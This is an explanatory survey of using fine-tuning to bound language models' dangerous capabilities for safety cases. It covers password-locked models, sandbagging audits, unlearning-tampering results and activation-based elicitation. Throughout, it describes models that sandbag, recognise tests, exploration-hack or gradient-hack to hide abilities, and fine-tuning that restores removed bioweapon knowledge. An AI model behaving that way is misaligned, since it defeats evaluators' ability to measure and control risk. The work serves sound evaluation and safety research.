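# Task-specific fine-tuning as an upper bound on a language model's capability

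## What does it mean to treat fine-tuned performance as an upper bound?

Task-specific fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on one kind of task. Developers mostly use it to make models more useful. Safety evaluators also use it to train a model on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, and take its score as an estimate of the best the model could ever do at that task. If the fine-tuned model still does badly, they conclude that the model poses little danger of that kind.

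Release decisions can depend on such conclusions. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe may write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often rest on the premise that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. But failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed, for example by fine-tuning it.

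### Why a low score can mislead

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the prediction error and changes it slightly in that direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a pretrained model with a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks.

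Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations of the task done well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. SFT therefore needs somebody who can do the task, while RL needs only a reliable way to recognize success. Either form can use LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed.

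Most users write a prompt, and perhaps put the model inside a scaffold (software that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts), but never change its weights. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean any procedure that aims to get the best performance a model is capable of, whether by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning.

A model can score low under prompting and still have the ability in question. The simplest reason is refusal: developers train commercial models to turn down harmful requests, so a low score on questions about weapons may measure only how often the model declined to answer. Evaluators often get round this with a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. That does not settle the matter. Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), an essay on the assumptions behind such tests, lists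 three ways in which a helpful-only model might still underperform:

- Some aversion to harmful tasks may survive the helpful-only training.
- The model may imitate people where imitation is a poor strategy. Asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it may write what a person would write in reply to such a request, without working out what would fool the detector.
- The model may be sandbagging, that is, underperforming deliberately so as to look safer than it is.

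Clumsy prompts and missing tools can have the same effect. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out such capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

### Three scores and two inequalities

"What the model can do" may refer to any of three scores. For a fixed model and a fixed task, let

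- **P** be the best score that any reasonable prompt and scaffold could reach, with the weights unchanged;
- **F** be the score that the model reaches after the evaluator's own fine-tuning;
- **A** be the best score that a stated actor could reach with a stated budget of money, computing power, data and skill, by any means open to that actor.

Of these only F is a measurement. Nobody can try every prompt, and A depends on work that other people have not done yet. The evaluator uses F to say something about the other two, and adds a safety margin m in case the elicitation fell short. This gives two claims:

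P ≤ F + m (the prompting claim)

A ≤ F + m (the actor claim)

If the claims are true and F + m is below the score at which the model would become dangerous, then neither a clever prompt nor the stated actor can raise the model's performance to that score.

The claim an evaluator needs depends on the access people will have to the model. An actor who can only send prompts cannot do better than the best prompt, so A ≤ P and the prompting claim is enough. If the actor can train the model, A may be far above P, and a bound on prompting does not limit A. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn the ceiling for misuse before attackers could try the same.

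Neither inequality follows from the measurement itself. A score of 45 proves that the model can reach 45 with that training, which is a lower bound on what is possible. The score doesn't rule out a better result from a better dataset or a longer training run. Inferring an upper bound from F always requires premises about how training works and how much better someone else might do it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing models for severe risks, contains both sides of this. Its tests are supposed to approximate everything that the assumed adversary could extract. They use the most capable settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, the best scaffolds then available, and fine-tuning if OpenAI intends to release the weights. Yet the next paragraph of the policy treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because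 scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. (In August 2026 Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may not last.)

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of such tests is to establish an upper bound. It argues that a company can do this by adding a conservative estimate of the gains from better elicitation to its results, and OpenAI's policy mentions no such buffer. The objection seems right. OpenAI promises to account for the uncertainty, but without a stated margin, outsiders cannot tell how much better than the test result the company assumes an attacker could do.

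How large should the margin be? No value of m is safe against every technique that somebody may invent. A participant in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* accepts this and proposes something weaker. Strict guarantees about future elicitation are out of reach, but evaluators could forecast a distribution of capabilities and act when its 95% upper bound crosses an agreed level. For the actor claim this would mean choosing m so that

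Pr(A ≤ F + m) ≥ 0.95.

The margin then becomes something to estimate from experience, above all from how far later results have exceeded evaluators' fine-tuned scores in the past.

Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100 and experts put the danger threshold at 60. Careful prompting gets the model to 30. The evaluators then fine-tune it on demonstrations by hired specialists, and it reaches 45. They add a margin of 10 to get an upper bound of 55, and approve the release of the weights because they conclude that no group with a similar budget could get the model to 60. A second team with the same budget then trains the same model by reinforcement learning against an automatic grader, and it reaches 62, which is above the danger threshold.

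The actor claim, that A is at most 55, is false because A is at least 62. The prompting claim may still be true, because the second team changed the weights and nobody has found a prompt that gets the original model above 55. The measurement of 45 was also correct. The evaluators' mistake was to assume that their training had come within 10 points of the best result possible on their budget, when the shortfall was at least 17. In this example, the shortfall came from training on demonstrations. Imitation pulled the model toward the specialists' level, and nothing in the training rewarded it for doing better. With a margin of 15, the evaluators would have set the bound at 60 and withheld approval.

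If the second team had spent a hundred times as much, its result would not have refuted the claim as stated, and the mistake would have been choosing the wrong actor. It doesn't matter to the actor claim whether the second team brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, because the danger is the same. It does matter to the prompting claim, because training that teaches the model something new raises F above what any prompt could reach, so the bound is still true but looser than necessary.

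### Why training on the task should help

The best-known argument for trusting fine-tuned scores is in *When can we trust model evaluations?* by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023). He separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. His argument for fine-tuning covers only capability evaluations, and the threat he considers is a model that recognizes a test and answers to mislead the testers.

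Prompting is close to useless for measuring the abilities of a model that deliberately gives wrong answers, because no training follows to discourage them. Testers also can't count on disguising the test. A cautious model could assume it is being tested until it sees something that is easy to check but very hard to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. If the model is fine-tuned on the task, deliberately bad answers during training raise the error, and gradient descent should remove whatever in the weights produces them.

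How far this holds depends on the kind of training, and Hubinger attaches a different assumption to each.

| Kind of test | What the evaluators do | What must not happen |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Prompt the model and score its answers | Evaluation gaming: the model recognizes the test and misleads the testers |
| RL fine-tuning | Reward the model's own successful attempts, then test it | Exploration hacking: the model avoids ever making a successful attempt |
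| Fine-tuning on examples like those in the test | Split one set of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other | Gradient hacking: the model's reasoning interferes with its own training |

Exploration hacking works because RL can reward only what the model does. If the model never succeeds, RL has nothing to reinforce, and the final score stays low even if the model could have done the task. Training on a random split of ready-made examples prevents this because the model does not choose what it trains on.

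In gradient hacking, a model might, for example, commit itself to failing badly whenever it noticed that its goals had changed. Small changes to those goals would then worsen its performance, so training would not make them. Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult, because the model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its own workings would affect it. He would probably trust fine-tuning tests until models are well into the superhuman range, except where a model can edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database. His post bases these claims on how gradient descent works and reports no experiment.

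Evaluators would have another reason to fine-tune even if no model ever deceived anyone. A small group of evaluators has perhaps a few weeks before a release to look for prompts that bring out dangerous behavior, while far more users can keep looking for years afterward. If both groups have the same access, the users will probably find more effective prompts, so the evaluators need an advantage that users lack, such as a version of the model without refusals or permission to fine-tune it. Training then makes up for the search they don't have time to do. Evaluators lose this advantage when users can also train the model, through open weights or a paid fine-tuning service, and they then have to rely on skill and money.

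### Bounding people and bounding the model

Redwood Research treats fine-tuning as part of a longer procedure. The procedure begins with a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task that is safer or easier to test than the dangerous one, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that result to the original risk. Fine-tuning is part of the elicitation step, so even with a perfect bound on the proxy score, the developer would still have to justify the extrapolation.

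The essay then distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation sets an upper bound on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do on its own if something in deployment triggers dangerous behavior that the tests did not. In both cases, the developer tests a substitute for an adversary it cannot test, and has to show that the substitute is at least as dangerous.

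For human attackers, the comparison with evaluators concerns labor and skill. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team is larger than the likely pool of such attackers, its members are probably more skilled, and it can read the same published research. It could not stand in for the whole machine learning research community, whose methods keep improving. The essay therefore proposes bounding the risk under present conditions and repeating the tests as methods advance. The developer must keep the weights secure so that it can still respond if a later test gives a worse result.

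This is the same as the actor claim. A bound on the model's own behavior is closer to the prompting claim, because the weights do not change, but the inputs come from the world and may not resemble any prompt an evaluator would think of. This bound is also harder to justify, because comparing staff and budgets does not help when the suspected adversary is the model itself.

### The chain of claims

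For the harder case Redwood Research spells out what a developer has to believe. The developer divides the tasks into a training set, which it uses for fine-tuning, and a test set, which it uses for the final score. A low test score then shows a real limit of the model only if three things are true:

1. **The test resembles the training tasks.** If the model would underperform on the test set, it would also underperform on the training set, where fine-tuning can act on it.
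2. **Training punishes underperformance.** Answers below the model's best bring a higher error or a lower reward.
3. **Punished underperformance disappears.** Where doing better would reduce the error or raise the reward, training does in fact make the model do better.

When tasks are plentiful, it is easy to make the training and test sets similar, because a random split will put every kind of task in both. But dangerous tasks are scarce. Redwood Research describes a developer with ten of them, five for training and five for testing, where the task of colluding with other models happens to fall in the test set. If a model sandbagged only on collusion, training would not correct it. Developers may also make the two sets differ on purpose, so that training does not simply teach the skill being tested.

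Imitation also creates a subtler mismatch, because the model continues human-written text during SFT but its own text during the test. A model that can tell the two apart could imitate faithfully in training and still underperform in the test.

Training penalizes underperformance only if the demonstrations or the graders' judgments are good enough. Models do not always perform best by working as people do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to copy human solutions might remove this habit even where it is the agent's best strategy, and so push F below what the model achieves without fine-tuning.

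Redwood Research is fairly optimistic that a model will stop underperforming if training penalizes it. A rule such as "do badly when tested" is simple and easy to remove. Very few examples are enough to remove refusals, and sandbagging may be similar. The essay lists several exceptions. The developer may be able to obtain only a handful of demonstrations. A model that sandbags rarely adds almost nothing to the training error, so the habit may survive, which is serious if succeeding at the task even once would be dangerous. Some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, might not come from direct training at all, and training may then be unable to bring them out. The essay also lists gradient hacking and exploration hacking, but Redwood Research worries more about the other, more ordinary failures, which looks like the right priority with current methods. Any remaining underperformance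 does no harm if the safety margin covers it.

A developer could avoid this chain by prompting a helpful-only model and arguing that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research considered that sufficient in January 2025 because it judged that models then couldn't sandbag selectively on the tasks that mattered most. The developer has to reassess this for each stronger model, and once the judgment no longer holds, has to return to fine-tuning and the three claims.

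According to the essay, whether they hold is a messy empirical question. One way to study it is to hide an ability on purpose and see whether training recovers it. Researchers do this with password-locked models, which show their normal ability only when the prompt contains a password (Krasheninnikov, 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*). Because the experimenters know the true score in advance, they can check how close F comes to it.

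## Does fine-tuning recover abilities that prompting misses?

When researchers hide an ability in a model, fine-tuning usually recovers it, often with a handful of examples and after prompting has failed. These experiments are the best evidence for the prompting claim, which is that no prompt will beat the fine-tuned score by more than the safety margin. In a few cases, though, models scored much lower after fine-tuning than they could with a prompt.

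### How a password hides an ability

Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which prompting missed an ability that a model had, and even in those cases nobody knows how well the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues instead built their own cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (NeurIPS 2024).

Researchers can lock a model behind a password by fine-tuning it on two sets of examples with the same kinds of problem. In one set, every prompt contains the password and the answers come from a strong model. In the other, the prompts lack the password and the answers come from a much weaker model. The locked model therefore has the strong model's skill but answers like the weak one unless the prompt contains the password.

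The researchers count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it show that ability. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. A password is also reasonable because it contains no hint about how to solve the problem.

Call the score without the password L and the score with it C. An evaluator who doesn't know the password fine-tunes the locked model and gets F. The share of the hidden performance that training has recovered is then

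R = (F − L) / (C − L).

If a locked model scores 10, the password raises it to 50 and fine-tuning raises it to 46, then R is 90%.

C, which researchers call the ceiling, is strictly a lower bound on P, the best score that any prompt could reach, because the password is itself a prompt. If F + m is below C, the prompting claim is false for that margin. If F reaches C, the claim has passed a test, but some other prompt might still do better than the password. In the study, the hidden skill was trained to be as good as possible to make this unlikely.

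It used four main tasks, with a different mix of models for each.

| Task | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password | Source of good demonstrations | Fine-tuned score compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Close |
| Math problems (12,500) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Close |
| Code critique: explaining why a program is wrong (3,726) | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques | Clearly lower |
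| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (15,439) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Close, but only with hundreds of examples |

Two design choices make the experiment resemble a real evaluation. The weak model first learned to imitate the strong one, so that it made a poor attempt at each problem instead of writing something irrelevant. The good demonstrations came from outside sources such as GPT-4, because an evaluator looking for a hidden ability has no samples of the model's own best work.

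### What demonstrations recovered

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, provided that training passed over it many times. MMLU needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a whole program or proof contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. (The question of how to measure this belongs with the cost of training data.)

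Prompting did much worse than fine-tuning on the same models. Showing the locked math model several solved examples in the prompt did not raise its score. Simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and guesses at the password also failed, unless a guess was very close to the real one. This comparison is weak evidence, because Greenblatt and colleagues didn't specifically try to make the locks resist prompts and don't recommend these models for judging prompting methods.

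Performance on code critique never reached the ceiling, however many reference critiques the researchers used for fine-tuning. They had trained the strong critique model partly with a form of RL, which taught it more than imitating the reference critiques could. When they instead fine-tuned the locked model on samples from the strong model, it came very close to the ceiling, so the shortfall came from demonstrations that the locked model could not imitate well. Evaluators of a real model could not use this fix, because they cannot collect samples of an ability that is still hidden.

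Weak demonstrations left a similar gap. The researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older model that makes many mistakes. The locked models outperformed Llama-7B, probably because its errors were hard to copy. But they often stayed far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

In 2024 Anthropic tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that if Claude 3 could do the tasks better than its predecessor, this training might not have brought out its full ability. That makes Claude 3's score weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

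### Demonstrations from other tasks

Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a locked model on 512 demonstrations from one domain, such as algebra, and tested it on other domains as well. In math, this worked as well as using demonstrations from every domain, and training on one level of difficulty worked for the others. On MMLU, how well the training transferred depended on the subject. Training even transferred between math and programming when the researchers had locked one model on both.

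Giving each domain its own password did not prevent this. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that training makes correct answers in general more prominent to the model, even when the demonstrations cover only biology.

In all these cases, the training domain was itself locked. Demonstrations from a domain that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance in other domains. Training a model on a safe task may therefore reveal little about its ability on a dangerous one. The result also supports Redwood Research's concern that a model could sandbag only on tasks left out of the training set.

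### Rewards in place of demonstrations

The researchers also tried to unlock the models when nobody could write a good answer but a grader could recognize one. In their simplest successful method, expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, the grader picked the 64 best answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They repeated this 50 times. In a second method, they had the model write two answers to each problem and trained it toward the better one.

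Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in code generation and code critique, but only when the locked model's weak answers were already right often enough. Pythia-1B is so bad at math that a locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution, and RL did worse as a result. When the locked model produced words at random, RL recovered nothing. The team also tried PPO, a standard RL algorithm, but couldn't get it to work well, which suggests that F can depend heavily on the evaluator's skill with a particular method.

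Training on mediocre demonstrations and then applying RL did better than RL alone. It often reached a high score in fewer steps because imitation supplied the first successes for the grader to reward, and RL stalls without them.

### Why so little training is enough

An earlier study suggests why one example can restore a skill that took billions of words to learn. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning creates and deletes abilities or mostly changes how a model uses the ones it has.

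Jain and colleagues worked with small artificial models because they could know exactly what the models could do. One model could count how often a certain symbol occurred in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count a different symbol, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number. A model can do well on such data by keeping its old counter and adding that number to the result. The researchers call a thin addition like this a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, could bring the old behavior back. They found supporting results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

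On this account, the password lock leaves the skill intact, and fine-tuning only has to remove the lock. That explains the good results but also casts doubt on them, because researchers who install a lock by fine-tuning may be testing evaluators against a shallow one that any further training would undo.

Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with a toy task in which small models apply a chain of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task properly before being locked. Others saw both kinds of answer from the start of training, so no unlocked version ever existed. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score, but they all unlocked eventually, and the number of demonstrations remained small. This partly addresses the worry, but these models had only 18 million parameters, and the researchers lacked the computing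 power to repeat the test on a realistic language model.

### Fine-tuning against the best known prompts

A password is one prompt that researchers know works. The prompting claim covers every prompt, and there are more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with the strongest prompt attacks available. They borrowed the engineering principle that a building should withstand heavier loads than it will ever carry. Someone who can change a model's weights has more power than someone who can only write prompts, so a model's score under such tampering might be a conservative estimate of what new prompts could achieve.

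Their test case was unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could be used in weapons. They then attacked the models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning. The table gives the share of correct answers.

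| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Seven unlearned versions | 0.24–0.32 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.57–0.71 |
| Version unlearned with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Tampering recovered most of the unlearned knowledge in seven of the eight cases, although the unlearning had looked fairly successful under prompt attacks. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and sixteen steps were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. TAR was more resistant, but it badly impaired the model's ability to write fluent text.

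When fine-tuning recovered more of a model's abilities, prompting tended to recover more too, though fine-tuned scores generally exceeded those from the best prompts. Fine-tuning also took fewer resources than the best prompt attacks, which matters to evaluators who have only a few weeks.

The training more likely brought back old knowledge than taught it afresh, because recovery was fast and no version ended more than a point above the original model's 0.70. Most ended somewhat below it. The training may still have taught the models a little, since the fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers, some from the same collection that the unlearning methods had used.

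The table's top row is a small counterexample. On the original model, with nothing removed, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack only 0.71. An evaluator who took 0.71 as a bound on prompting, with no safety margin, would have been wrong by four points. Che and colleagues claim an empirical regularity, and five known attacks are a limited stand-in for the attacks users will invent later.

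### A blind test with sandbagging models

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection without that knowledge. A red team of three or four people built five models, and a blue team of similar size tried to find out which of them were underperforming.

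Two of the five models were sandbaggers. Both were Llama models with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate one with 8 billion unless given a password. Cedar underperformed on almost everything, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises in which it used software tools. Oak's password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of the tools. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them strange habits, such as switching languages or piling up negatives, to draw suspicion.

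In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried a range of prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, and it recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for deployment. Prompting misled the team because honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did when given a new prompt, sometimes even one unrelated to the task.

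The second phase allowed training, with a limit of 80 hours. For each test, the team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained on it for many passes and kept the highest-scoring version. Cedar's scores rose sharply and ended higher than the scores its password produced on every test where the team trained it. The team now recognized Cedar as a sandbagger but still classified only two models correctly overall. It ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from its password.

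Training on other tasks worked less well than training on the hacking exercises themselves. Training on demonstrations of science questions raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but Oak gained nothing on the hacking exercises from training on reasoning or coding tasks. Oak's result is consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from an unlocked domain help little.

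Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't work either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the models still underperformed, and their scores on the other tests mostly went down. *The Elicitation Game* had earlier found that such training could recover hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues suggest the results differ because the training data in that study was closer to the test.

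Honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the small reference model on some reasoning tasks. These gains are false positives for a team trying to detect sandbagging, but they are useful to an evaluator who wants an upper bound because they show that ordinary prompting had understated an honest model's score too.

Several models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and the model could repeat the demonstrated game. The high score is therefore almost no evidence of skill at the game. Oak may have gained because training taught it something new or because the password had never revealed everything it could do, and the experiment doesn't show which. In both cases F errs on the high side, which is the safer direction for a bound on prompting.

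Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task itself to remove possible sandbagging, at least for now. They add several cautions:

- Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Open-ended work such as research may be harder.
- With ten models (including those from a practice game) and one blue team, the study supports no estimate of how often the method would fail.
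- A model that reasons step by step may have a style of its own, and demonstrations from another model could disrupt it.
- A real sandbagger might notice that it is in training, perform well there and go on underperforming elsewhere. These models had learned a fixed habit and had no reason to protect it.

### Reaching hidden abilities by other routes

If fine-tuned scores approach a model's true limit, quite different methods should reach about the same scores. Two papers from 2026 allow a comparison. Both use methods that work on activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes while processing a prompt, and the simplest versions of these methods don't change the model's weights.

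Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, start by recording a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, along which honest and dishonest processing differ. During the test they replace each activation h at a few chosen layers with

h − (h · v)v + t v,

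where v has length 1 and t is the typical honest value along it. The formula erases the activation's own position along v and puts the honest position in its place.

Across eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance, and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. When the researchers gradually moved one model's activations from the locked value toward the honest one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then jumped. This may explain why *The Elicitation Game* found that steering did not work. Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction without setting them to a particular value, so the push may have fallen short of the threshold.

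The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but in the main experiments grafting used honest activations obtained by running the model with the password, which a real evaluator would lack. When Le and colleagues obtained the activations without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. The honest activations can come from a different subject, since those recorded on school science questions recovered about 90% of a hidden ability in hazardous subjects, but the model still has to be behaving honestly when they are recorded.

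*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. It reports that when a model underperforms, some heads become less closely coordinated with the group they normally work with. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model instructed to answer wrongly scored 24% on MMLU, and switching off the most affected heads raised its score to 53%. The researchers then fine-tuned a few extra parameters for those heads on four demonstrations, and the score reached 71%, compared with 68% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same number of demonstrations.

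Fine-tuning on very few examples can also be unreliable. In the same comparisons, a Qwen model fine-tuned on four demonstrations averaged 77% on a science test, with a standard deviation of 32 points across runs. With sixteen demonstrations, it averaged 92%, with a standard deviation of one point. An evaluator who trains once on four examples could easily get a bad run and mistake it for the model's limit. Running the training several times and keeping the best score would avoid this.

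The results on two password-locked Mistral models are worse for the prompting claim. With five solved examples in the prompt, the models scored 58% and 51%. Full fine-tuning averaged 28% and 18%. LoRA, the better fine-tuning method, reached 39% and 21%, about 19 and 30 points below prompting. Fine-tuning probably fell short because it had too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds to unlock a multiple-choice task. Still, the results show that P ≤ F + m can fail badly with an ordinary prompt and an ordinary training method.

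Le and colleagues report a failure that is harder to dismiss. They added circuit-breaking to a password lock, training the model so that its internal activations are disrupted whenever the password is missing. With the password, the model still performed nearly as well as it could. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, and grafting, a very different method, recovered none. Fine-tuning therefore missed most of an ability that a prompt could reveal.

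Other results suggest that circuit-breaking isn't always this strong. Che and colleagues included it among the eight unlearning methods they tested, under the name representation rerouting, and tampering raised accuracy from 0.26 back to 0.66. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two circuit-broken Mistral models and reached 58% on one and 29% on the other. A longer or better-designed training run might have succeeded where Le and colleagues failed, but an evaluator who had seen only Le and colleagues' fine-tuned score would have had no sign that it missed any ability.

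### From planted abilities to unknown ones

The locks in these studies are all artificial, and there are reasons to expect natural gaps to be harder to close. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models extensively on the hidden skill, so it could readily reappear once the lock weakened. A skill that a model learned incidentally during pretraining might be less prominent. Their locks also followed a simple password rule, whereas a real model's performance may depend on its circumstances in more complicated ways. The researchers had even built the weak answers by imitating the strong model, which gave RL an unusual amount of help.

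Fine-tuning may well close some natural gaps more easily. When a model misunderstands the answer format or has seen few tasks of the right kind, the evaluator doesn't have to overcome a trained habit of failing. The improvements in honest models during the auditing game came from closing gaps of this kind. It is least certain that fine-tuning would work on a model that underperforms through its own reasoning and could adapt to attempts to train it, since none of these experiments included such a model.

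Even if artificial locks were perfect copies of natural ones, another problem would remain. The researchers could measure R only because they knew C. A real evaluation has no password, so the evaluator sees only F. Adding training data until the score stops rising does not reliably reveal the model's limit. In the code critique experiment, the score stopped rising below the ceiling, and it did so again with demonstrations from Llama-7B. Without the password, both plateaus would have looked like limits of the model, though the demonstrations caused them.

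Evaluators could put a password lock on a copy of the model they are testing and check whether their own demonstrations, training method and budget recover the known score. If they don't, a low score from the same method on the original model deserves little trust. Evaluators could also try several unrelated methods, since a limit that holds under imitation, RL and changes to the activations is more credible than one that holds under imitation alone. Neither check can rule out an ability that all the available methods miss, as the circuit-broken model shows.

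Success on such a check would support only the claim about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their locks to hide abilities that a prompt could otherwise reveal, and they say their results may not indicate what someone could do with added tools or more training.

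## How much training data does it take?

A few demonstrations can be enough to bring out a password-locked model's skill because the model already has it. When an ordinary model scores low, nobody knows before training whether it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't show it. Evaluators call training *eliciting* when it brings out an ability the model already had, and *teaching* when it adds a new one. Teaching usually takes far more data than eliciting.

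Every evaluator has a budget, so it matters how much a model improves per training example, which is called its sample efficiency. If sample efficiency is high, a few dozen examples may bring the model close to the best score that any amount of similar data could produce, and a small safety margin covers the rest. If it is low, the same examples take the model only part of the way to that score, and anyone who can pay for more data will get a higher score from the same starting weights. An evaluator can't tell from a single score which case applies.

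### Facts that a model half knows

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured the difference with facts that are easy to check. The Human Phenotype Ontology gives each medical sign a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The researchers took 800 of its terms and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each code 50 times, with some randomness in the answers. If at least one of the 50 answers was right, they counted the fact as latent knowledge, even if the model's most likely answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 facts for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

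| | Facts with latent knowledge | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of passes before the model gave the right code | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of the facts per pass, at pass 2 | 9.7% per pass, at pass 4 |
| Share learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The model gave 2.8% of the codes correctly at the start and 71.9% at the end. It also had more latent knowledge of some facts than of others. It needed one pass on average for facts where at least a tenth of its 50 answers had been right, and 3.4 passes for facts it had got right less often.

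An evaluator who stopped after four passes would probably have found most of the latent facts but missed most of the others. Even 20 passes weren't enough to find the limit, because the model was still learning some of those other facts at the end. The facts are arbitrary codes, so a model can only memorize them. A skill with general rules, such as finding flaws in software, may emerge at a different rate, but latent abilities are still likely to appear before the rest.

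### How few parameters are enough

Another way to tell eliciting from teaching is to limit how much of the model can change. Elizabeth Donoway, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her co-authors did this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). They chose a few of a model's parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the result with full fine-tuning. The share of the gap that the small run recovered is

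(score with few parameters − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even the larger number is tiny for models with billions of parameters, and far below what LoRA normally trains. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes, including reasoning models. The researchers picked the parameters at random, so choosing them more carefully might reduce the number needed.

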